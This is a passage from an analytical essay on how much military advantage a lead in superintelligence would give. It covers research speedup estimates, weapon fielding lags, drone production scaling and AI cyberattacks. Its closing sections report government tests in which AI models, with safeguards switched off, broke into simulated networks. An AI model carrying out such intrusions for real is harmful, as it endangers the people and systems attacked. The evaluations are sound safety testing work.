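MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the fullest argument for an r of 10 or more in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI's grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model of a given quality falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power companies have for running models grows about 2.5-fold. AI starts from a low base, but once it matches the research effort of all humans, its growth rate will largely determine how fast total research effort grows.

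Progress grows more slowly than the number of researchers, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures and people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. This figure is plausible because research effort growing at 4 per cent a year increases about fiftyfold in a century, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time requires roughly a further tenfold increase in researchers.

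Their projections are far above 600. In the cautious scenario, companies can no longer train bigger models and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but AI's research effort still grows fivefold each year once it matches the human level. That is about ten-million-fold growth in a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress. In the fast scenario, AI does speed up its own improvement, and its research effort grows 25-fold each year.

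A ten-year average is a poor guide to the value of a one- or two-year lead, however, because growth of this kind starts slowly. The table shows the progress made in each year under a simple version of the model. Each figure is also what a one-year lead is worth at the end of that year.

| Year after AI matches human research effort | Cautious scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 |
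| Second | 9 | 48 |
| Third | 24 | 79 |
| Fourth | 36 | 82 |

The value of a one-year lead therefore depends heavily on when it occurs. Just after AI matches human researchers, a year is worth very little, but two or three years later, when the leader's systems might count as superintelligence, it is worth decades of technology in either scenario. An intelligence explosion is closer to the fast scenario, in which a one-year lead exceeds the Gulf War gap during the second year.

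All of this assumes that research requires only thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for laboratories, pilot plants and slow experiments will hold progress back, but they give several reasons to expect a century of progress in a decade anyway. AI researchers could make theoretical advances, mine old data, and replace some experiments with simulations, for example in materials science and robotics. Where experiments remained the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to designing the best ones and analysing the results. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories and later staff them with robots. To be safe, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the growth they think necessary to 10,000-fold, which even the cautious scenario exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

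One of their replies is much weaker for weapons than for science in general. They point out that a century of overall progress could arrive even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced far enough. But a missile needs a working engine, heat shield and guidance system at the same time, so it can't be ready before the slowest of these is. No amount of progress in mathematics makes up for a heat shield that burns through.

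### Physical time

Suppose AI did all the thinking in a weapons programme instantly, but making materials, building prototypes and testing them took as long as before. Then r could not exceed 10 if this physical work used to fill a tenth of the schedule, or 5 if it used to fill a fifth. An r of 20, which a one-year lead requires, would be possible only if the physical work used to fill no more than a twentieth. AI would shorten some of this work by choosing better tests and running more of them side by side, so the limit depends only on the part that cannot be shortened. In many programmes that part is probably more than a twentieth of the original schedule.

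MacAskill and Moorhouse picture the Manhattan Project running ten times faster, so that the first bomb falls three months after the project starts. The real project shows why such a speedup would be difficult. In 1944 the physicists at Los Alamos had to abandon their simpler design for a plutonium bomb because reactor-made plutonium turned out to set off its own chain reaction too early. A few of them had suspected that it might, but nobody could measure the effect until engineers had built a reactor and used it to make some plutonium.

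A less restrictive model gives a different answer. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally in AI research, and that more of one can always make up for less of the other. If the number of experiments stays fixed, the pace of progress then rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times the labour, a tenfold pace 100 times, and a twentyfold pace 400 times. Labour must also keep growing to sustain that pace, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

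This model favours the leader when applied to weapons. Aschenbrenner's billions of automated scientists would easily supply 400 times the present labour, and r could go well beyond 20. Much of the disagreement about r is therefore about whether extra thinking can always replace a missing experiment, or only up to a point. The answer surely differs between fields. Engineers already test many aircraft shapes on a computer before building a wind-tunnel model, because they understand the physics of airflow well, but they have no comparable way to learn how an untried alloy will behave after ten years in salt water.

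### Problems that stay hard for any computer

Mathematicians have a separate reason to expect limits. Some computing problems get harder so quickly as they grow that no realistic computer could solve the large cases exactly. Pebblebed, a venture capital firm, argues that such problems are common enough in the natural world to limit a superintelligence much as they limit people, and it uses cryptography as its model of a barrier that strong AI will not remove. Cryptography is an awkward example because nobody has proved that breaking the common systems is hard, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in some that are now in use.

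*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, makes the general reply that complexity theory describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger, but leaves out the extra resources an AI could bring, the large reductions in computation available on problems of practical size, and situations in which a slight edge in intelligence brings a big edge in results. This seems right for most military planning. A navy needs a better convoy route than the enemy expects, which is usually easy to compute, even if finding the best possible route might take longer than the age of the universe.

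The argument from computational complexity is stronger where complexity prevents simulations from replacing experiments. On ordinary computers, every known general method for exactly simulating interacting electrons needs exponentially more computing resources as the number of electrons grows. Physicists therefore use approximations, which work well for many materials but badly for some of the most interesting ones, including high-temperature superconductors. AI could suggest millions of candidates for such materials, but people or machines would still have to make and measure them.

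### A tenfold speed-up under the sea

The best-known worked example of faster military science concerns undersea sensing, where high-temperature superconductors matter. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in this field ten times faster. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. In this scenario, before the last of them set out on its first deployment, the science of undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The navy does not assume such rapid progress in its planning and purchasing cycles.

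Pruet and colleagues describe faster science in general, not one country's lead. But by the same arithmetic, a country two years ahead would have sensors about twenty years more advanced. It is less certain how many submarines that country could then find, because the other side would change how it hides them.

Pruet and colleagues suggest a route to such sensors. Superconducting instruments can detect the faint magnetic disturbance of a metal hull, and materials that superconduct at higher temperatures would make them far more practical at sea. AI was starting to help in the search for these materials when the paper appeared in February 2026, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. Pruet and colleagues present the tenfold speed-up as an assumption, writing that there are "very few measurements" of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it forward.

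Instead they found a very wide spread of opinion. Kapoor and Narayanan, whom they quote, warn that AI might slow science down, because researchers may keep a wrong theory for longer if it gives good predictions. At the other extreme, the head of Microsoft wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, which is another r of 10. The same figure appears in Aschenbrenner's essay and in the submarine example, and in all three cases it is given without a derivation. MacAskill and Moorhouse do the most work, but they too chose a century in a decade first and then calculated what it would take.

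### What AI has sped up so far

The best measurement so far comes from AI research, where conditions for a large r are about as favorable as in any field. Most experiments run on computers, the results are easy to score, and the researchers know the tools better than anyone. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and gave its results in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks.

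The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

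Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that because computing power contributes part of the progress in AI, researchers must speed up their own contribution two to three times to double the overall pace. By the square-root rule, this takes four to nine times as much labour. She puts the present figure at around ten because the easier ideas are already gone, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If she is right, researchers who work ten times faster have made progress only twice as fast, even though AI experiments don't require materials such as steel or explosives.

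Both figures are likely to change. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The doubling is therefore not a limit on what superintelligence could do. The relation between the two figures is more useful than either alone, because it is the first real evidence of how much faster thinking must become to speed up research that also depends on experiments.

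By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October by Google DeepMind, another leading laboratory, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. People remained involved even where AI was taking over parts of the work. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported that month that people still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google attributed the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

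A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. In an interview published on 29 November, he called it a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His account is compatible with Google's report. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI can do a large share of the work while the pace of progress stays the same, because progress would have slowed without it. The interview was also partly meant to explain a faster release schedule, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Google's report is still the stronger evidence about speed, but it covers only Google and only the period up to October.

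AI also seems much better at carrying out research than at finding new methods, or at least it did in the autumn. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The published technique has an AI teach itself from its own mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time and achieved at most 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. One task is weak evidence, and the models are changing quickly. By late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting that the relevant abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

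### From proofs to physical weapons

AI now makes major discoveries in mathematics. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that by the next day the proof was in a form a computer could check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

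These results are strong evidence that AI can have ideas that the best people failed to find for decades. But they come from mathematics, the field that physical experiments slow down least. A mathematician needs no test range, and a wrong proof wastes only computing time. The proofs are therefore directly relevant to codebreaking, algorithms for guidance and planning, and better simulation methods, all of which militaries use. They are very weak evidence of how fast AI could develop an engine or an explosive.

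Biology is a closer parallel to weapons research, and the results there are more modest. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. CNN reported in October that a researcher who had done his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen called it essentially the same as an unpublished finding that the team there had shared with Claude. Even if the agents found it alone, the episode fits both sides of the argument about experiments. They would have made a discovery from existing data in less than a day, as MacAskill and Moorhouse would predict, but the system's function was still unknown in early October, and establishing it will probably require laboratory work.

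The most striking result in medicine has hardly any bearing on r, because it is in diagnosis, which applies existing knowledge. Microsoft reported in October, in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, that its diagnostic system solved 83 per cent of a set of very hard simulated cases, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. A similar system might help an army find faults in its vehicles or read its intelligence reports faster, but it would not speed up the development of the next generation of vehicles.

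No evidence from 2026 measures r for physical weapons directly, so any figure is partly a guess. r probably varies by technology. It could be far above 10 for software, which can be built and tested on a computer. Small drones might come next, because a team can build one in days and learn from a crash at little cost. r would be much lower for submarines, missile engines and new materials. If physical work limits it to between 3 and 5 for these, a two-year lead is worth 6 to 10 years of progress in them, well short of Aschenbrenner's 20 to 30.

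A leader would then be decades ahead in software but only several years ahead in hardware. That might still be a very large advantage, since much of what a modern weapon can do depends on its software. Better guidance, target recognition and coordination could improve existing missiles and drones without new materials or engines. In the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, better software for interpreting blurred images would have helped the coalition's aircraft in bad weather.

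## From designs to weapons in service

Even a design decades ahead of its time is no use in battle until the weapon has been built. Engineers must build and test a prototype, manufacturers must learn to produce the weapon, crews must train with it, and commanders must work out how to fight with it. The fielding lag is the time between finishing a design and having useful numbers of the weapon in service with trained forces. If this lag is longer than the lead, the rival will have its own superintelligence before the leader has fielded its first new weapons.

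### A slow fighter and a fast one

The American F-35 fighter and the P-51 Mustang of the Second World War went through the same steps at very different speeds. NAVAIR's *F-35 Lightning II* dates the F-35's development contract to October 2001, and Key.Aero's *Lockheed Martin F-35 Lightning II* gives its later milestones. History of War's *Timeline for the P-51 Mustang* gives the Mustang's dates.

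| Step | F-35 | P-51 Mustang |
|---|---|---|
| Go-ahead to first flight | 5 years (to December 2006) | 6 months (to October 1940) |
| First flight to first production aircraft | 4 to 5 years (to 2011) | 6 months (to April 1941) |
| First production aircraft to first operational unit | About 4 years (to July 2015) | 10 months (to February 1942) |
| Total | Almost 14 years | 22 months |

In both programmes, most of the time came after the first flight. The Mustang's designers went from design to prototype in only 102 days, according to Museums Victoria, but the aircraft took another 16 months to reach a working squadron. A superintelligent designer would also have saved some of those 16 months, because much flight testing exists to find and correct designers' mistakes, but it could not have trained the pilots.

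These totals also leave out the time needed to field "useful numbers" of aircraft. *The F35 History Timeline* records that the US Marines declared their version of the F-35 operational with just ten jets. The Mustang contributed most to the war as a long-range bomber escort, a role it began only in December 1943. By then engineers had given it a better engine, and heavy losses had persuaded American commanders that bombers could not defend themselves. Counting the change of doctrine, the fast Mustang programme took more than three and a half years.

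A few weapons have entered service much faster. During the 1991 Gulf War the US Air Force wanted a bomb that could reach deep bunkers, and its research laboratory, AFRL, says it developed and deployed one in 28 days. Engineers fitted an existing laser-guidance kit to bodies cut from old artillery barrels. Aircrews dropped only two in the war. Such speed is possible when the parts already exist and only a few weapons are needed.

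Peacetime procurement is slower than ever. The average American programme now takes more than 12 years to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The Pentagon's rapid route is meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025 started with technologies that were not ready, and some have ended without producing anything usable. A government that feared for its survival would cut a lot of the paperwork. Delays from unready technology would be harder to cut, because a superintelligence would presumably propose many things that nobody had built before.

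### Comparing the lag with the lead

Suppose again that the United States builds superintelligence in January 2030 and China in January 2032, and that new weapons take four years to field. The first American weapons designed by superintelligence enter service in January 2034, when China has already had superintelligence for two years. China's first such weapons follow in January 2036, so only the United States has them for two years. The fielding lag delays the American advantage by four years but does not shorten it.

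This works out so neatly because both countries take equally long. In general,

time alone with the new weapons = lead + follower's fielding lag − leader's fielding lag.

If China needed three years instead of four, the United States would have the new weapons to itself for only one year. If China needed two, both countries would get them at the same time, despite the American lead in AI.

Differences of that size are quite possible. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. If new weapons required new factories, this difference alone would use up 15 to 18 months of an American lead. The United States could avoid most of the loss by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. In *When will AI transform the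 physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. Faster factory construction is one way this could happen.

The follower can also use the delay to prepare. In the example, China's superintelligence has two years before the first new American weapon arrives. It can study what spies, satellites and test flights reveal, and any countermeasure that takes less than two years to field will be ready in time. New jamming software or cheap decoys would qualify, but a new class of interceptor missile might not. China could instead copy the American designs, which would save it research, but it would still have to build the factories. It could also attack before the weapons were ready.

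The leader is much better placed when the lag is short. If fielding takes one year, the American weapons arrive in January 2031, and China faces them for a year without a superintelligence to guide its response. The Gulf War comparison fits this case best. A new weapon that took as long to field as the F-35 would not meet the condition, one as fast as the Mustang would meet it with two months to spare, and small drones could probably meet it comfortably.

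Very fast research also makes it harder to decide when to start production. A production line needs a fixed design, and if research makes ten years of progress per year, a weapon that takes four years to field will be 40 years behind the leader's laboratories when it enters service. The leader could always wait for a much better design, but if it kept waiting it would never field anything. It would probably do best to choose weapons that factories can produce quickly and then improve their software after delivery.

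### Why armies are slow to change

Some sceptics think the hardest part comes after manufacturing. For their OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American national security figures, many of whom called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's military impact is "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process". He argued that access to AI does not help an army that cannot absorb it.

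In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. High costs keep poor countries from adopting it. Large organisational changes are hardest for old, successful militaries, whose senior officers made their careers in the existing way of fighting. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required large organisational changes. Britain built the first ones, but by 1941 the United States and Japan had learned to use them far more effectively.

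Small drones are cheap but require militaries to change a great deal, so Horowitz's theory implies that many countries will get them and that the most adaptable, which may not include the leader in AI, will use them best. But the theory does not clearly imply that a lead is less valuable, because the same obstacles slow the follower. If a military needs five years to learn a new way of fighting, a rival that copies its weapons must still spend five years learning to use them. Slow adoption hurts the leader mainly when the follower learns faster.

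In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through society. They expect the spread to take decades because people, organisations and laws change slowly. One of their examples is the electric motor. For decades factory owners gained little from it because they just replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

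Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anything like superintelligence is coming, so someone who assumes it is has already rejected part of their case. Their argument about organisations still applies, but it is weaker for war than for business. A factory owner who ignored electric motors in 1900 could stay profitable for years, but an army that ignores drones at the front loses soldiers within days. Ukraine and Russia have both reorganised much faster than any peacetime military. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects people to resist robot factories in ordinary life but thinks competition might force governments to remove obstacles to military production. However, a country that is safely ahead may face less of that pressure than one trying to catch up.

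People will still learn at today's speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold speedup in technology, with no speedup in people, to everyone being awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Ten years' worth of new equipment would be introduced and replaced during a pilot's one year of training.

Replacing pilots with AI would remove most of the training delay, because a company can copy a trained AI into a million drones in an afternoon. But the government must then be willing to let machines fight with little supervision, which is a large change of doctrine. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) that any military which keeps people in control of the fighting will lose to one that doesn't. But he also thinks AI systems may collapse when they encounter something outside their training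 data, and he wants well-trained human forces kept ready for the ground war. Militaries need exercises and trials to find out which situations an AI cannot handle, so handing over control has a fielding lag too.

### Robots that build robots

Advocates of the short-lead argument reply that an industrial explosion would shorten the delay in production. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought set out three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). First, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. Much later, machines that assemble products at the molecular scale might double in number within days or weeks.

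Evidence for the yearly doubling comes from Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, to calculate how fast the economy could grow if it manufactured its own workers and reinvested all its output. He found that it would double in about a year, or somewhat longer but well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra people to staff them. Binder assumes no new inventions and AI that only matches human workers, so growth with superintelligence might be faster.

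He also considers that some jobs might be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in every 20, he replies, the workers released from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good reply for the economy as a whole, but a weaker one for a particular weapon, where only a few hundred specialists might have the one skill that machines lack.

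The more serious problem is that growth would start slowly, because today's economy has few robots that can work unaided and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity output to take about four years to double and another two to double again. He writes that a two-year head start "in a doubling economy means four times the production", which is true once output doubles every year. On his electricity figures, however, the leader would be generating four times its original output after six years and a follower two years behind would be generating twice its own, so the head start would mean twice the production.

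Aschenbrenner accepts that robots might cause a delay of "a few years", because engineers would have to solve the remaining software problems, test robots in the real world, and build the first generation in ordinary factories. He treats this delay as minor, which it is for long-run economic growth. But it is as long as the lead whose value he is trying to establish, so the follower could have superintelligence before the leader's robot factories had copied themselves once.

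### From eight million drones to a billion

Aschenbrenner imagines the leader with "billions of drones". Lacey reports that Ukraine makes eight million a year and hopes to double that within a year. He gives no source, and the number may be what Ukrainian factories could make rather than what they deliver. It is high compared with Denain and Rivière's estimate that the whole world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, but it is good enough as a starting point for an illustration.

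Increasing output 125-fold, from eight million to a billion a year, takes about seven doublings. The doubling time therefore largely determines how long the increase takes. It also determines how much larger a two-year head start makes the leader's output, if the two countries began level and later grow at the same rate.

| Doubling time | Time to reach a billion a year | Leader's output relative to follower's, with a two-year lead |
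|---|---|---|
| 33 months (world trend, 2022–2025) | 19 years | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 7 years | 4 times |
| 6 months | 3.5 years | 16 times |
| 3 months | 21 months | 256 times |

If production doubles every three months, the leader reaches a billion drones per year before a rival two years behind has begun to expand. Courage and ingenuity are unlikely to make up for being outproduced 256 to one. If production doubles every year, the leader's advantage is fourfold. That is still large, but China makes most of the world's small drones, so the United States might need all of it just to match China's output.

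American aircraft production in the Second World War shows how quickly a rich country expanded weapons production without AI. According to the official figures in *Aircraft and Equipment*, factories delivered 6,028 military aircraft in 1940 and 95,272 in 1944, almost exactly four doublings in four years. Output more than tripled in 1941 but grew by only 12 per cent in 1944.

Production of combat aircraft grew faster than those totals. Nearly half the aircraft built in 1940 were trainers, while most of those built in 1944 were bombers and fighters. Deliveries of heavy bombers rose from 61 to 15,173 over the same period, about eight doublings, or one every six months. A country can evidently increase production of one weapon much faster than its whole economy grows if it diverts workers and materials from other production. But the United States began with many unemployed workers and a huge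 car industry ready for conversion, and it is far easier to multiply output when starting from 61 bombers than from eight million drones.

Other industries expanded at very different speeds when war came. In the most comparable cases that Denain and Rivière collected, sudden demand raised the yearly growth multiple by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2. The growth of American tank output rose from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold a year. Synthetic rubber output grew about as fast, but the industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with enormous government spending. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American and European output of artillery shells grew only about 1.7-fold a year. Denain and Rivière think a similar shock would cut the doubling time for drone output to between 10 and 16 months.

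They then imagine that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027 and ask how many drones the world could be making a year by the end of 2030. They consider 100 to 200 million achievable and 300 to 500 million ambitious, while a billion "still looks hard", chiefly because it would require so many propellers and perhaps chips. These figures are for the entire world and assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't build other robots. A superintelligence could surely organise the work better and redesign drones around scarce parts, but it would still have to start with the machines that already existed.

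A country that spends more than $800 billion a year on defence could, in an emergency, find the money for a billion simple attack drones a year, which would cost $500 billion at the Ukrainian price of around $500 each. Materials might be a bigger obstacle. A kilogram of explosive for each drone comes to a million tonnes a year, many times what American military plants make now, and explosives production can't be safely expanded by trial and error.

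A doubling time of about a year looks like the best estimate for the early period, with six months possible for a few favoured weapons. Doubling every three months would probably require better robot factories than today's technology allows. The leader might have such factories several years after reaching superintelligence, but is unlikely to have them in the first two years.

### Adoption in 2026

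The US military has shown that it can field a cheap weapon within a typical lead, at least in small numbers. *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, reports that the Pentagon got its LUCAS attack drone through procurement in 18 months. American forces in the Middle East received the drone in December 2025 and used it in the first wave of attacks on Iran in 2026.

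Engineers did not have to invent anything for LUCAS, which is a copy of the Iranian Shahed-136, a drone Russia had been firing at Ukraine since 2022. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that in March 2026, with the war under way, the Pentagon was still only planning mass production. So the world's richest military took more than three years to go from seeing a simple, successful drone to having a few of its own. That delay is a bad sign for a leader that needs to field new weapons quickly, and also for a follower that hopes to catch up by copying.

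More complicated equipment did much worse. The US Army has been trying to give soldiers headgear that overlays information on what they see, but GAO reported in June 2026 that the Army had yet to deliver a usable version after three successive efforts over eight years.

Software entered service fastest. Lacey writes that Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for combining intelligence from hundreds of sources, made targeting five times faster, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude made it another ten times faster. In his account, this allowed American forces to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. Most of the aircraft and missiles were of types that had been in service for years.

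### Old weapons with new software

This suggests that improving the software on existing hardware would avoid most of the fielding lag. If superintelligence arrived in January 2030 and the first upgrades took three months, American forces would have them by April, 21 months before China had superintelligence. Drone control is an especially promising place to start. Lacey mentions a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person controlled 110 drones 97 per cent of the time, and a Chinese claim of one person controlling 200. Even at 200 drones each, it would take five million operators to fly a billion drones at once, so a fleet of that size is useful only with software that needs hardly any operators.

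Weapons upgrades are not always quick, however. The Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s for a year from July 2023 because the software for their improved computers was not ready. AI could write that software far faster than people did, but somebody would still have to fly the aircraft to check that the radar and weapons worked with it. Older weapons may also lack the computing power or sensors to benefit from new software.

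The larger limit is the number of weapons. Targeting in Iran was 50 times faster, but it did not produce 50 times as many strikes. There were about 340 strikes a day, a lower rate than in the Gulf War of 1991, when coalition aircraft flew some 40,000 attack sorties in six weeks without AI. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but the 1991 force could attack more often because it was much bigger. Once planners have more targets than bombs, finding targets faster adds little. Better software could make each missile more likely to hit something important, and that might be enough to win a short war against a conventional army. In a long war, the leader would use up its missiles and have to wait for factories to make more.

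## Cyberattack as an advantage that needs no factories

Hacking might make up for the shortage of missiles. A program that breaks into one computer can break into thousands of others with the same flaw, and copying it costs almost nothing. This is the main support for Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. The drone swarms and pathogens he lists alongside hacking must be made in a factory or laboratory. A hacking AI needs only computers, which the leader already has from developing the AI.

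The fielding lag therefore nearly disappears. Suppose the United States builds superintelligence in January 2030 and China in July. Hardly any new missiles or aircraft could enter service in those six months, but a cyberattack might be ready by March, leaving four months to use it. Some delay would remain, because attackers have to map the rival's networks and identify the machines that matter. They may also have to wait for someone on the other side to install an update or plug in a device.

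### What it would take to disable a military

To shut down an army by hacking alone, an attacker would have to reach computers not connected to the internet, make many different systems fail at about the same time, and keep them down despite attempts to repair them. Political leaders would also want to know beforehand that the attack would work, since a failed one could start a war they would have to fight with ordinary weapons.

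Militaries keep many of their most important networks physically separate from the internet, an arrangement known as an air gap. Weisiger thinks even an AGI would have "no reliable way" around this. Air gaps can be crossed when people carry devices or software across them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached an isolated Iranian enrichment plant in about 2009, probably on memory sticks, and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. The attack took years to prepare, and Iran replaced the machines within months. A superintelligence might be much better at fooling a technician or tampering with a supplier's software, but it would still have to wait for somebody to carry something across. Weisiger is right that this isn't reliable, because an attacker can't count on hundreds of air gaps failing in the same week.

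Systems are more likely to fail together when they have more in common. Suppose a country has 100 air-defence sites that run different software, and an attack on each has an independent 95 per cent chance of success. On average five sites would keep working, and the chance of disabling all 100 would be only about 0.6 per cent. If all the sites shared one flaw, a single attack might have a 95 per cent chance of disabling all of them, but a 5 per cent chance of disabling none. In a conventional war, the cyberattack would not need to disable every site, because the attacker could bomb any that survived.

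Victims of cyberattacks have usually recovered quickly. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by working the switches by hand. About an hour before Russia's 2022 invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe, including some that Ukraine's army used, but Ukrainian forces switched to other links and kept fighting. Weisiger points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in this war, where Russia has had every reason to use all its capabilities. He concludes that a country can be much better at cyberwar than its enemy and still be far from leaving that enemy defenceless.

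This is good evidence about human hackers attacking a country that had years of practice and a lot of foreign help, but weaker evidence about superintelligence. A superintelligence might find new ways in while the defenders were still closing the old ones, and six-hour repairs would help little if it could attack again before they were finished.

### From failure to success in seven months

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that a later version of the model succeeded in six out of ten attempts.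 That version also succeeded in three out of ten attempts on a test that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as an attack on an industrial control system.

AISI and the security firm SpecterOps then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken through in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The times and costs are from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

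| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra tests in mid-November, seven months after reporting the first success on the weakly defended network. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

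A jump from constant failure to constant success is less surprising given that an attack with many steps succeeds only if every step does. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 90 per cent of the time and cannot retry, it completes the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it does so about 72 per cent of the time. Real models can retry many steps, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a fairly small improvement can turn near-certain failure into likely success. This effect is the best reason to take the claim about months seriously.

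A gap of that size already existed in 2026. In the middle of that year, AISI found that two leading Chinese models that anyone can download were about as good at hacking as American models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap between downloadable and closed models had been six to ten months. AISI cautions against using the newer figure to predict whether downloadable models will match the large jumps that followed.

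The Zero Energy test favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15 hours, which would have given defenders plenty of time to notice something. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, but this hardly matters here, because a government using its own model for war would do the same.

Avoiding notice also seems to be the models' least improved skill. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on short tests of simulated network attack and of finding and exploiting flaws, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94 and 85 per cent. On evasion, the new model scored 52 per cent and the old one 51. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could be a real danger to real-world systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

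That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability "Critical". AISI thinks its own results support that rating for both models. OpenAI gives this rating only to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems unaided, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", and Irregular's assessment covers only the earlier Astra model. In any case, a simulated company is very different from an army's command network.

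### Flaws that everyone shares

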